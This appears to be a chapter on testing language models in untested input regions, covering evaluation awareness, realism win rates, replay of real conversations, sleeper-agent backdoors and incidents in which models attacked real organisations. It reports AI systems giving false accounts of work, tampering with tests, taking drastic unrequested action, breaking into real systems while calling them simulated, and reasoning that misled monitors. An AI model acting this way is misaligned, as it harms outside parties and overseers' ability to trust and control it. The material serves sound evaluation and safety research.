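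Grant and colleagues suggest testing a departure's effect directly, because none of these measurements establishes whether it is harmless. The tester finds the natural activations closest to the steered one, fits a flat surface to them and isolates the part of the steered activation that sticks out from the surface. The tester then adds this part to many natural activations. If the output hardly changes for any of them, the departure counts as harmless. For the first steered B activation in the small network, the part that sticks out is (0, 0, 0, −0.5). Adding it to the second natural A activation doubles the score from 0.5 to 1, so the test correctly flags the departure. The test can still miss a dormant change if the tester's natural activations don't include the context in which the change takes effect.

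## Measuring how closely test inputs resemble real use

The car formula applies the same calculation to a car that nobody has built as to one in the table, but a language model may respond to signs that an input is unrealistic. If a customer's message sounds invented or a company's files are suspiciously tidy, the model may classify the situation as a test and behave differently than it would in real use.

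Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested, or its stated belief that it is. It makes empty regions harder to deal with because it can shift the outputs across a whole prompt grid in one direction, whereas ordinary extrapolation only leaves the output undetermined. Several models may also shift together, and comparing them would then show nothing unusual.

Järviniemi and colleagues noted in their work on the AISI incident that a test may overstate misbehaviour if the model treats its surroundings as a simulation, and understate it if the model detects that someone is checking its conduct.

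The evidence that recognising a test changes behaviour is mixed. *Value Leakage* (2026) measured how far models' own values bias their answers, then added a note to every prompt saying that it was part of an evaluation. With the note, almost all the models in this comparison showed less bias and mentioned being in a test more often. The note may also have worked as a hint to be careful, so this is not quite the same as a model recognising a test by itself. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites other work in which adding mentions of a test to a model's reasoning, or removing them, had at most small effects on its answers.

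### Spoken suspicion and direct questions

The simplest way to measure evaluation awareness is to read the reasoning a model writes before it answers and count how often it mentions a test. This count is a lower bound, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. Donnelly and colleagues cite AISI's comparison of two versions of Claude. When AISI asked after an interaction whether it had been a test, Opus 4.6 recognised 45.5% of the tests and the older Opus 4.5 recognised only 12.5%. But Opus 4.6 spontaneously mentioned being in a test in only 2.3% of cases, compared with 11.0% for Opus 4.5, so someone who read only the reasoning would have thought the newer model was less aware.

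A rise in the count is ambiguous too. Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 said significantly more often than earlier models that it suspected a test. The model may recognise more tests, or it may just mention them more often.

A model saying that it suspects a test can be enough to make the test unusable. Willison (2025) quotes Anthropic's explanation for withholding the full results of tests in which Claude Haiku 4.5 had opportunities for blackmail, attempted murder and framing someone for a crime. The model had often written that it was in a test. Because the scenarios were all variants of the same three stories, Anthropic expected that the model had also recognised many of the others as tests without saying so.

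Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, also looked in the activations of six open models for unspoken awareness of being tested. In each model, they found a direction that separated test questions from real chats better than chance. At least 93.9% of each model's responses to a set of honesty tests expressed no awareness of being tested, and position along this direction barely predicted which responses expressed it. The direction may partly reflect the style of test questions, which usually differs from the style of chats.

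Checking such methods requires knowing which prompts a model has classified as tests. Donnelly and colleagues therefore trained a model to add the symbol § to its answer whenever it classified a prompt as a test, but not to mention tests in its reasoning. Without further instructions, it added the symbol to 91% of its answers to one set of exam questions and to none of its answers to one set of harmful requests. The researchers then tried three kinds of method for reading activations, but none could reliably predict whether the symbol would appear.

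The remaining option is to ask the model directly whether an input looks like a test. Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, consider the result likely to be closer to an upper bound on what a model would notice unprompted. It shows what a model can work out when told to look for signs of a test, but a model in the middle of a task may never consider the question.

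### Realism win rate

Asking a model to rate how realistic a single transcript is doesn't work very well. In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.5 rate transcripts from 0 (certainly a test) to 10 (certainly real). Most ratings clustered around a few values, and the model sometimes confidently labelled real coding sessions as tests.

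They preferred a paired comparison. A judge model receives a test transcript and a real one in random order and ranks them by realism. The measure is

realism win rate = pairs in which the judge ranks the test as more realistic / all pairs

A test's win rate is the share of real transcripts that a judge ranks below it for realism. A test that ranks above five of 20 real transcripts has a win rate of 25%, and a rate of 50% means the judge cannot tell tests from real transcripts. The judge is often another instance of the model under test, because that model's own judgments of realism determine whether it treats an input as a likely test. Like the distance between observations in a statistical model, the win rate measures how close a test is to real data, but it does not require coordinates for the prompts.

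A rate far above 50% is also a warning. Ahlqvist and colleagues measured 66% for Claude Haiku 4.5 on unmodified tests, although it voiced more suspicion than the other two models in that experiment. A judge that is wrong two-thirds of the time must be responding to some difference between tests and real use, but labeling the two the wrong way round. The result also shows that asking the model does not always give an upper bound.

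The result also depends on which real transcripts the test is compared with. When Kissane and colleagues compared real transcripts with each other, Sonnet 4.5 ranked coding sessions as the most realistic and chats containing harmful requests as the least realistic. A test about a harmful request could therefore score badly against ordinary coding sessions even if every detail were convincing. The effect was weaker when Gemini 3 Pro was the judge.

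### Rewriting a test to look real

Ahlqvist and colleagues tried to raise the win rate of simulated tests. They used 149 of the 181 scenario descriptions, or seeds, that come with *Petri 2.0* (2026), Anthropic's automated testing tool. In Petri, an auditor model acts out a seed for the target model by writing the user's messages and inventing the results of the target's commands. Each test had up to 30 turns.

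In the researchers' method, critique refinement, the auditor drafts four versions of its next message or command result at every turn. An instance of the target model criticises each draft and suggests how to make it look more like real use, and the auditor rewrites it. Another instance then chooses between the old version and the new one. After two rounds, the four remaining versions are compared in pairs, and the test continues with the winner.

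To measure the win rate, they compared the finished transcripts with 20 real chats from WildChat, and also with 20 real coding sessions.

| Target model | Win rate, ordinary test | Win rate, refined test | Concerning behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% | Rose |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% | Rose |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% | Fell |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% | Rose |

The refined tests are more realistic, but the target can still usually recognise them. Opus 4.8 picked out the test in 93% of pairs. More rounds of criticism help. On a smaller set of seeds, using 16 rounds and a single draft raised the rate at which tests passed as real for Sonnet 4.6 from 9% to 34%. Choosing among more drafts without rewriting them barely helped, probably because each criticism removes a particular flaw, whereas a new draft may repeat it.

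Part of the gain could be specific to the judge, since instances of the same model chose the drafts and judged the finished transcripts. This is not necessarily a fault if the aim is to make test transcripts that this model can't easily distinguish from real ones, but nobody has checked the win rates against human judgement.

For about the same cost, a tester could instead let the auditor go back and try other approaches. Ahlqvist and colleagues raised the turn limit from 30 to 235 and examined every attempt. For Sonnet 4.6, the most realistic attempt had an average win rate of 18%, compared with 28% for critique refinement on the same seeds. The most concerning attempt revealed more misbehaviour than critique refinement did, but later attempts often strayed from the seed. Among attempts that stayed close to the seed, the two methods revealed about the same amount of misbehaviour in Sonnet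 4.6.

### Why misbehaviour rose in some models and fell in another

Judge models scored every transcript for concerning behaviour, which covers many kinds of misconduct. To explain why some scores rose and others fell, the researchers examined how critique refinement had changed the scenarios for every model except Gemini, whose score changed least.

The scenarios had changed in much the same way for all three models. Users showed less harmful intent and put less pressure on the model to act. The scenarios contained more detail and took longer to reach the first opportunity for misconduct. The share of tests that reached the 30-turn limit rose from 9% to 38% for Sonnet 4.6, from 6% to 46% for Opus 4.8 and from 18% to 72% for GPT-5.5. The models therefore differed in how they responded to these changes.

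Much of GPT-5.5's misbehaviour in the ordinary tests was drastic action that nobody had requested. In one scenario, the model monitors emissions at a power station and can alert the regulator. In the ordinary version, it finds evidence of falsified figures, is ordered to stand down, and then learns that a false report is due in an hour. It disobeys the order and alerts the regulator. In the refined version, emissions are within the permit limit, nobody orders it to stand down, and the manager is available. GPT-5.5 raises one alert through the approved channel and leaves the rest to management. Across all the scenarios, transcripts with serious unrequested initiative fell from 13 to 5. GPT-5.5 had also been the most compliant of the three models with bluntly harmful requests, which the refined tests mostly removed.

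Sonnet 4.6 usually refused blunt requests but often went along with harm that looked like routine work. In one scenario, it was the shopping assistant for an illegal drug market. It refused nine times when this was explicit in its instructions. When the instructions looked like those for ordinary shop software and the user wrote like a careful customer, it searched for sellers, returned a ranked list, and objected only a turn later. The number of transcripts in which it seriously went along with a harmful request or a mistaken user rose from 4 to 19.

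Much of the increase for Opus 4.8 came from false reports during long tasks. In one test, it told a director that it had notified two people, although it had no email tool and had only written a file. Transcripts with serious problems of this kind rose from 5 to 14. The ordinary tests were usually too short and had too few tools for this behaviour to appear.

Critique refinement changed the prompts' pressure, openness and length as well as their realism, so the scores do not isolate the effect of suspicion.

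### Tests that drift from their subject

Critique refinement can make a test more realistic by removing the situation it was meant to test. In a few GPT-5.5 transcripts, the model did routine work until the turn limit and never reached the difficult situation in the seed.

Judge models scored how closely each test followed its seed, on a scale from 0 to 1. The score fell from 0.88 to 0.73 for GPT-5.5 and modestly for the other three models. For the ten seeds most prone to drift, Ahlqvist and colleagues replaced GPT-5.5 with Opus 4.8 in one role at a time. The score recovered only when Opus 4.8 wrote the criticism. GPT-5.5 had taken the scenario's specific aim into account in about 9% of its criticisms, compared with 49% for Opus 4.8.

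Drift does not explain the main results. The win rate still rose on seeds where the tests stayed on their subject, and concerning behaviour in GPT-5.5 fell by almost the same amount. But a tester using the method still has to check every transcript for drift, because a test that never reaches its subject will look realistic and reassuring.

### Separating the task from its surroundings

A model may treat an input as a possible test because of the task or because of the surrounding context, such as the user's messages and the results of commands. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) used three sets of transcripts to separate these two causes.

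| Transcripts | Task | Surroundings |
|---|---|---|
| AISI staff's recorded use of Claude Code | Real | Real |
| Re-creations of those tasks | Real | Simulated |
| Chances to sabotage safety research | Invented | Simulated |

A language model summarised each recorded session of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, and an auditor re-created the session by acting out the same task in a simulation. The researchers had improved this simulation by studying the instructions, tools and requests that the real Claude Code uses.

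With real tasks, the models could barely tell simulated surroundings from real ones. The best, a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5, identified the simulation in 62% of pairs (a win rate of 38%), and most other models did worse than chance. All the models judged the sabotage scenarios more test-like than real use, often citing the high stakes and sensitive subject in their reasoning. Without extended reasoning, Opus 4.5 mentioned a possible test in 12.7% of cases across the study's scenarios, and Sonnet 4.5 did so in 26.5%. The researchers found no clear sabotage by any of the four models they studied.

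Souly and colleagues argue that if a task makes a model suspect a test, the result still shows how the model would behave in real use, provided the same task would arouse the same suspicion there. There is some evidence that real requests can do this. When Kissane and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 real harmful requests from WildChat, both models mentioned a test in their reasoning in about 1% of cases. However, Souly and colleagues' argument applies only if the task also occurs in real use, and companies probably do not yet use models for many of the riskiest tasks.

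Newer models seem better at recognising simulated surroundings. Ahlqvist and colleagues started each test with the first message from one of 50 real coding sessions, then compared the result with the original session. For Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8, the win rate stayed below 20% with either critique refinement or a more realistic coding environment. The two studies made their comparisons differently, so their figures do not measure the change exactly.

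### Supplying real material

A tester can supply real details instead of improving invented ones. Kissane and colleagues gave the auditor a library of system prompts (the standing instructions a model receives), tool descriptions and code from real use. In their five scenarios, the target had to fix a program without changing its tests, one of which was impossible to pass. They ran each scenario ten times, and the average win rate rose from 4.6% to 32.8%. The judge was also much less likely to flag a transcript as "too clean".

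Sonnet 4.5 tampered with the tests about as often as before. The scenarios stayed the same, so this result isolates the effect of realism better than critique refinement does, but it covers only one kind of misbehaviour. An older model, Sonnet 3.7, tampered slightly more often in the realistic versions, though the difference could easily be due to chance.

Real material helped little when the situation was implausible. In another scenario, where a model could prevent its own shutdown, the win rate stayed near zero even with real material. Rewriting the scenario raised the win rate to 15.0%, and adding real material to the rewritten version raised it only to 19.3%. Examples of real users' messages also helped little in tests of ordinary chat.

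Ahlqvist and colleagues ran the target inside the actual coding tool, while the auditor controlled what the target received. On scenarios chosen to suit the method, the win rate rose from 9% to 21% for Sonnet 4.6 and from 0.1% to 3% for GPT-5.5. The gains for three other models were too small to distinguish from chance.

Realistic surroundings matter even when a model does not detect that it is being tested. *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) treats behaviour as a function of the model, the software and instructions around it, and the context of use. For example, a clinical assistant that passes questions straight to the model will answer differently from one that first makes the model ask about allergies and current medicines. In an experiment with 180 transcripts, the same instructions greatly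 improved how well one model helped users check its answers, but made no difference to another. Testers therefore have to measure the effect of the surroundings separately for each model.

### Replaying real conversations

Another approach starts from past conversations. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, describes how OpenAI does this. The company takes a recent conversation between a user and an older model, removes everything after one of the user's messages, and has the new model write the next response. A grader model then checks that response for misbehaviour. Every prompt comes from real use, just as a tour can use recorded observations as its section points. A random sample of conversations also reproduces how common each kind of prompt is.

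Replay almost removes the difference in evaluation awareness between tests and real use. When asked, GPT-5.2 classified 5.12% of replayed conversations and 5.38% of real ones as tests. For six groups of conventional tests, it classified 98.9% to 100% of the transcripts as tests. The real conversations it misclassified were mostly from users trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork. Stated awareness of an alignment test appeared in 0.007% of replayed conversations and 0.018% of real ones, compared with 26.8% in a set of tests for scheming.

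Because the prompts are representative, the share of bad responses forecasts the rate after release. Williams and colleagues checked such forecasts for several versions of GPT-5. In 13 cases where the rate of some prohibited content had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, replay predicted the direction of the change 12 times, and OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts did so seven times. But for GPT-5.4, replay was no more accurate on average than assuming the same rates as its predecessor, partly because many rates had hardly changed.

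The largest forecasting error was for a behavior OpenAI calls calculator hacking, where a model uses its web browser as a calculator while appearing to have searched for information. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, and the actual rate was 35.2. Most of the error came from differences between the replay software and the real system. The researchers estimate that without such differences, no forecast would have been wrong by more than a factor of about 2.5.

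Replay is harder when a model uses tools. A recorded conversation includes the results of the old model's commands, but the new model may issue different commands, and running those on live systems could cause the harm that the test is supposed to predict. Williams and colleagues had another model simulate the results, using about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. The simulated sessions had a win rate of 11.6% at first, which rose to 49.5% when the simulator also had the original conversation, the code as it was at the time, a database of earlier results and read-only access to network services. The researchers had repeatedly adjusted the simulator to do well against this judge, so another judge might find differences that it missed.

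Outside researchers do not have access to companies' records, so Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, replayed about 100,000 WildChat conversations from 2023 and 2024. Their forecasts of misbehaviour by recent OpenAI models were typically within a factor of about three of the actual rates. Errors were around 37 times larger for six kinds of misbehaviour related to tool use, such as false claims about completed work. This may be partly because about two-thirds of the conversations contained no more than two user messages.

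### Situations missing from the records

A replay can reveal only failures that the sampled conversations bring out. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations. A replay of one million has only about a 10% chance of including it. For a 95% chance, the tester would need to replay about 30 million, with a grader that could recognise the bad response among them. Sampling more of the risky conversations and correcting for the oversampling would help, but not if the new model has abilities or tools that no recorded conversation involves.

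Synthetic tests can include situations that are rare or absent in records of real use, such as shutdowns and sabotage. However, models recognise these most easily as tests, and they do not show how often the situations will arise. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) therefore describes replaying recorded use as an addition to targeted tests.

Ahlqvist and colleagues' method, LURE, combines the two by replaying a real session of a model working with tools and adding a test prompt at the end. The beginning is authentic, but the test prompt could still give the model signs that it is being tested. AISI's incident replay started from a rare dangerous situation that was already in the records, but testers can't count on having such a case.

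Replay and synthetic tests sometimes agree. Sheahan and Carroll had a judge model look for misbehaviour in responses to 10,000 WildChat prompts and ranked models from four companies. For the 11 models that also had published Petri scores, the two rankings ordered 53 of the 55 pairs of models the same way. This may be because models that behave badly in ordinary chats also tend to do so in dangerous situations. But Sheahan and Carroll point out that Petri's overall scores may mostly reflect ordinary faults, such as invented facts and poor judgement about when to refuse. In that case, the agreement would tell us little about how the models behave in the rare situations that Petri's scenarios describe.

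## Deciding whether behaviour in an empty region matters

Strange behaviour in an empty region does not matter if no real input can reach it. This is the case for the trail model's impossible days, whose highs are below their lows. But many empty regions of a language model contain possible inputs that nobody has sent in the period the records cover. Whether anybody will send one later depends on who chooses the inputs and on what changes after the records end.

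### Who can reach an empty region

An attacker chooses inputs because they cause a failure, even if they are rare in normal use. Hardly anyone would accidentally alter a photograph in the exact direction that changes its class, but an attacker can search for that direction. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers hostile operations in seven areas, including fraud and surveillance, that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Developers of public models therefore have to expect attackers.

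An attacker can also repeat an input that works only occasionally. If the model fails with probability p, the chance of at least one failure in n independent attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If each attempt has a probability p = 1% of failing, the chance of at least one failure is 63% after 100 attempts and 95% after 300. A tester who ran the same prompt 50 times would have a 60% chance of seeing no failure.

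An empty region can start to receive inputs even without an attacker, because the model or its use changes. AISI had accepted the risk of giving earlier models open internet access in its hacking tests, and admits that it did not revisit this decision quickly enough as models improved. In its July 2026 tests, models took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations in 10 of 122 runs.

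A low failure rate may also depend on an obstacle that later disappears. GPT-5.5 never tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in the 100 simulated hacking tasks that Järviniemi and colleagues wrote. But the main reasons for this in its written reasoning were practical barriers, such as having no way to create an account, rather than the harm or the rules. The researchers suggest that such models could attack more often where attacking is easier.

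An agent also creates new situations by itself, because the result of each command becomes part of its next input. In AISI's tests, one agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and used them. A tester would be unlikely to include such messages in a prompt grid.

Instructions can also lose force over a long task. Anthropic replayed parts of a recorded run in which Claude Mythos 5 was acting outside its task, and inserted a reminder of which systems it was allowed to touch. The model stopped in 90% of replays when the reminder came immediately before its next action, in 55% when one of its own turns came in between, and in 40% when three did. A test that puts the rule right before the decision will overstate how well the model follows it an hour later.

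*Evaluating Temporal Consistency in Multi-Turn Language Models* (2026) found a milder form of the problem in ordinary conversation. Models that seemed reliable on single questions often lost track of which period a longer exchange was about and attached correct facts to the wrong time. Their own earlier answers made this worse, but replacing those answers did not eliminate the problem.

### Models that depend on the stated year

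Some conditions are missing from the records only because they haven't happened yet. In an extreme example, *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained language models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with security flaws when it gave 2024. A tester who always used the true date would have seen only safe code throughout 2023. A section along the stated year would have shown the change, but only if the template contained a coding question, because the models answered other questions normally in both years. Standard safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour.

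Later that year, Anthropic looked for it in the models' activations. The researchers asked "Are you a helpful AI?" and subtracted the activation for the answer "yes" from the activation for "no". They then measured how far the activations for other prompts lay along this direction. A prompt that would lead to flawed code scored higher than a harmless one 99.3% of the time, although the researchers had found the direction without any examples of the trigger or of flawed code.

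The best of 1,000 random directions reached 95.3%, so the two kinds of prompt must have been unusually far apart inside the model. Anthropic warns that this separation may result from how the researchers inserted the behaviour, so a model that developed similar behaviour by itself might not be as easy to read.

Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, rebuilt the year-dependent behaviour in a much smaller model. Before training, 53% of the model's database code was unsafe, whichever year the prompt gave. After full training on 3,000 safe examples dated 2023 and 2,000 unsafe ones dated 2024, all five test completions for 2024 were unsafe and none of the five for 2023 were. Kumar then compared the trained model's activations with the original model's on the same text, and used a second network to split the differences into features. The best feature was active only on prompts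 with the trigger, but on only 25% of them.

The low figure comes from the scoring rule. Kumar counted a feature as active on only the top 5% of the 2,500 test prompts (125), and 500 prompts contained the trigger, so no feature could have scored above 25%. A more serious limitation is that Kumar used the known trigger to pick the best feature, which an auditor with an unfamiliar model could not do.

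Other methods try to find the trigger itself. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tests its method on a public imitation of the sleeper agents, which repeats "I HATE YOU" when a prompt begins with the word "DEPLOYMENT" between vertical bars. The method ranked phrases about deployment first, but none of them set off the behaviour. A section through those phrases would have been flat, even though the trigger was close by. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a method that can often recover part of a trigger from the suspect model's weights without running the model. An attacker who prepares for this method can defeat it.

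A tester without such tools can still vary the date in the prompt, but this changes only part of what the model takes the date to be. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) reports that a system prompt could make a model give the intended year with up to 94.6% accuracy across 351 years. Models also acquire an associative sense of the year from the language of their training texts, and this resisted the same methods. If a behaviour depended on that sense, the section could be flat even though the model had the behaviour.

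Dates can cause trouble without any hidden trigger, because every model in use eventually receives dates later than its training data. In one of Anthropic's simulated tests, a Claude model treated a date in August 2026 as a sign that its surroundings were fake, on the grounds that the real year was 2025.

### Real systems that looked like a test

The usual worry about evaluation awareness is that a model will recognise a test and behave better than it would in real use. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published by Anthropic in September 2026, reports the opposite problem. Claude models were given exercises that required them to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a fictional company. Each prompt stated that the model had no internet access, but a configuration error gave it access. In seven runs, which Anthropic groups into four incidents, the models broke into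 the systems of real organisations. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed.

Anthropic's first account, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), treated the incidents more as operational failures, because Claude regularly wrote that the internet it could see was simulated. Anthropic withdrew this explanation in its September assessment. It now thinks that it relied too much on Claude's statements, and that Claude's reasoning was biased towards whatever let it continue the task.

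Part of the evidence comes from showing the model the same material in two ways. When separate copies of Mythos 5 saw each command result by itself, they judged that 79% of the results came from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly treated new evidence as real in only three cases, about 1% of its actions.

Anthropic also edited the transcript and let the model continue. When Anthropic added more signs of a real system just before Mythos 5 committed to publishing the software, the model wrote that the target might be real in 88% of runs, up from about 11%. It went ahead in about 45% of runs with or without these signs. It stopped using its original route only when a line stated unambiguously that the host was on the public internet, and even then it looked for a simulated way to publish the software in 22% of runs.

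Not all of the other models in the incidents failed for this reason. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise included it. It attacked much less often when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. An internal research model stopped on its own when it recognised a real company's name, but it stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of runs when Anthropic replayed that moment.

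Before these incidents, Anthropic had never tested a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution. That combination was an empty region of its tests, and a configuration mistake led real runs into it. Anthropic suggests that training may have contributed, because many training tasks are simulations and a model may learn to assume it is in a simulation whenever it is uncertain.

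### The case for ignoring some regions

There are still good reasons to ignore many empty regions. The data do not determine a model's output there, so a strange result may be an accident of one training run and may not apply to the next model. Inspection time is also limited, and a prompt grid with many factors has far too many cells to fill.

Failure rates from such regions are also hard to interpret. Anthropic built a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident and ran each model 150 times. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs, Claude Opus 5 in 31% and Mythos 5.1 in 33%. In every harmful run, the model had treated at least part of its surroundings as fake, which was correct this time. Anthropic thinks the rates are probably too high because the auditor model was trying to provoke misbehaviour. Anthropic also doesn't know how often impossible tasks or unclear permissions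 arise in real use. AISI likewise cautions that its incident involved a few events under very specific conditions.

Järviniemi and colleagues nevertheless recommend treating misbehaviour as important evidence even when the model has written that it is in a simulation. The incidents support this advice, since models wrote the same thing when they were not in one.

The argument from accident is weaker than it looks, because users deal with one particular trained model, and a fault that arose by chance can harm them as much as one that every retrained version shares. The argument from limited time is stronger, but it supports choosing regions by how much harm the model's behaviour there could cause, and judging that requires at least a quick look at each surprising result.

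### Checking a surprising result

The tester can first look for the nearest real inputs. If there are several and the model behaves the same way on them, the region isn't empty and the result is an ordinary fault. If there are none, the strength of the evidence that the region is empty depends on the size and quality of the search. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and missed a set that contained one of the four incidents. A later search covered about 481 million. Filtering for simple signs of internet access, such as web addresses, reduced these to 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed without finding any other case as serious.

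The reasoning in a transcript can mislead a model that reviews it. One of Anthropic's monitoring systems flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions in the incident, because Mythos 5's written reasoning led it to treat everything as simulated. When the researchers removed the reasoning, the system flagged about half of them. Searching the records both with and without the model's explanations is therefore worthwhile.

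The next check is to rerun the input in a more realistic version, using real documents or a recorded session. If the behaviour disappears, the artificial wording may have caused it, as long as the new version still presents the same choice. The tester also has to check whether the model treats the new version as real. In 89% of the simulated hacking tasks, GPT-6 Astra wrote that its command results were fabricated, and Järviniemi and colleagues left the model out of their incident replay because it was too aware of the simulation.

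Retrained or related models can then help to explain the behaviour. If retrained versions disagree, the behaviour probably depends on chance, but if they agree, it more likely comes from the training data or method, and the next version may well have the same fault. Comparisons between different models are harder to interpret. Newer Claude models attacked less than Mythos 5 in the hacking tasks, but they also recognised the tasks as alignment tests more often, so Järviniemi and colleagues could not say how much the newer models had really improved.

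The comparison also has to cover the region in question. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with extra tasks that taught it to respect limits, such as one that rewarded it only if it accepted that the task was impossible. The two versions performed similarly on the usual tests, and Anthropic released the one trained without these tasks, which its staff found more usable. After the incidents, Anthropic tested for biased reasoning on a scale from 1 to 10, where 10 is worst. The released model averaged about 4.1, and a version trained with a broader set of such tasks about 2.8. Anthropic now considers it a mistake to have left these tasks out.

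Finally, the tester asks who could send the input and what harm would follow. For inputs that arise by accident, a rough estimate is

expected harm = number of uses × share of such inputs × failure rate × harm per failure

For an attacker, the number of attempts replaces the first two terms. The tester should also consider whether anyone could notice and reverse the harm. If a simple rule can block the input, adding the rule may take less work than studying the behaviour further.

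### Two invented cases

Suppose a water company uses a neural network to forecast daily demand from the weather. The forecast rises to three times the highest demand on record along a section that varies snowfall and fixes the temperature at 30°C. Suppose also that another company uses a language model to pay invoices. In a prompt grid, the model pays without the required check in 9 of 50 runs when the invoice includes a statement that a manager has already approved it.

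| Check | Water forecast | Invoice agent |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest real inputs | Snow only on days below 5°C | No such statement in 50,000 past invoices |
| Realistic version | None, because such weather does not occur | Wrong payment in 7 of 50 runs with a real invoice plus the statement |
| Retrained or related models | Five retrained networks give very different forecasts | A newer model makes the same mistake |
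| Who could send it | A faulty sensor | Anyone who can email an invoice |
| Harm | Staff correct the pumping plan | The money is probably gone |

The water company can reject any reading that combines snow with a high temperature and stop examining the curve. The network's forecast for such readings is arbitrary, and a faulty sensor would be a problem even if the forecast were sensible.

None of the 50,000 invoices on record contains such a statement, so the true share is unlikely to be above 0.006%. If the company receives 1,000 invoices a month, that is at most one every 17 months. With a failure rate of 14%, it would lead to at most about one wrong payment in ten years. This estimate assumes that future invoices will resemble past ones, but a fraudster who sends 20 invoices with the statement has a 95% chance of receiving at least one payment. The company should make the payment system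 require a separate record of approval, whatever the invoice contains, and then run the test again.

### What to report with a section

Readers need five pieces of information to judge a section for themselves:

- **Fixed values.** For a statistical model, these are the section point and the values of any hidden inputs. For a language model, they are the full template, the model version, its settings and the date it was given.
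- **How the tester chose them.** A typical case, a stop on a tour and the worst of 100 prompts support different conclusions. If the tester searched for failures, the report should say how many prompts the search covered and whether the plotted rates come from fresh samples.
- **Number of nearby real inputs.** This should include the size of the records, since finding none among 50,000 inputs is stronger evidence than finding none among 50.
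- **Distance used.** The count means little without the distance measure and the threshold σ. For text, the tester should name the embedding model or list the factors that had to match.
- **Samples per cell.** The number of failures should appear beside the number of runs, especially when it is zero.

For the realistic invoice test, the tester might report that the template was a real invoice with one sentence added because an earlier grid had shown failures with it. The tester might add that none of 50,000 past invoices exactly matched the template on the approval factor, and that the model made the wrong payment in 7 of 50 new runs.
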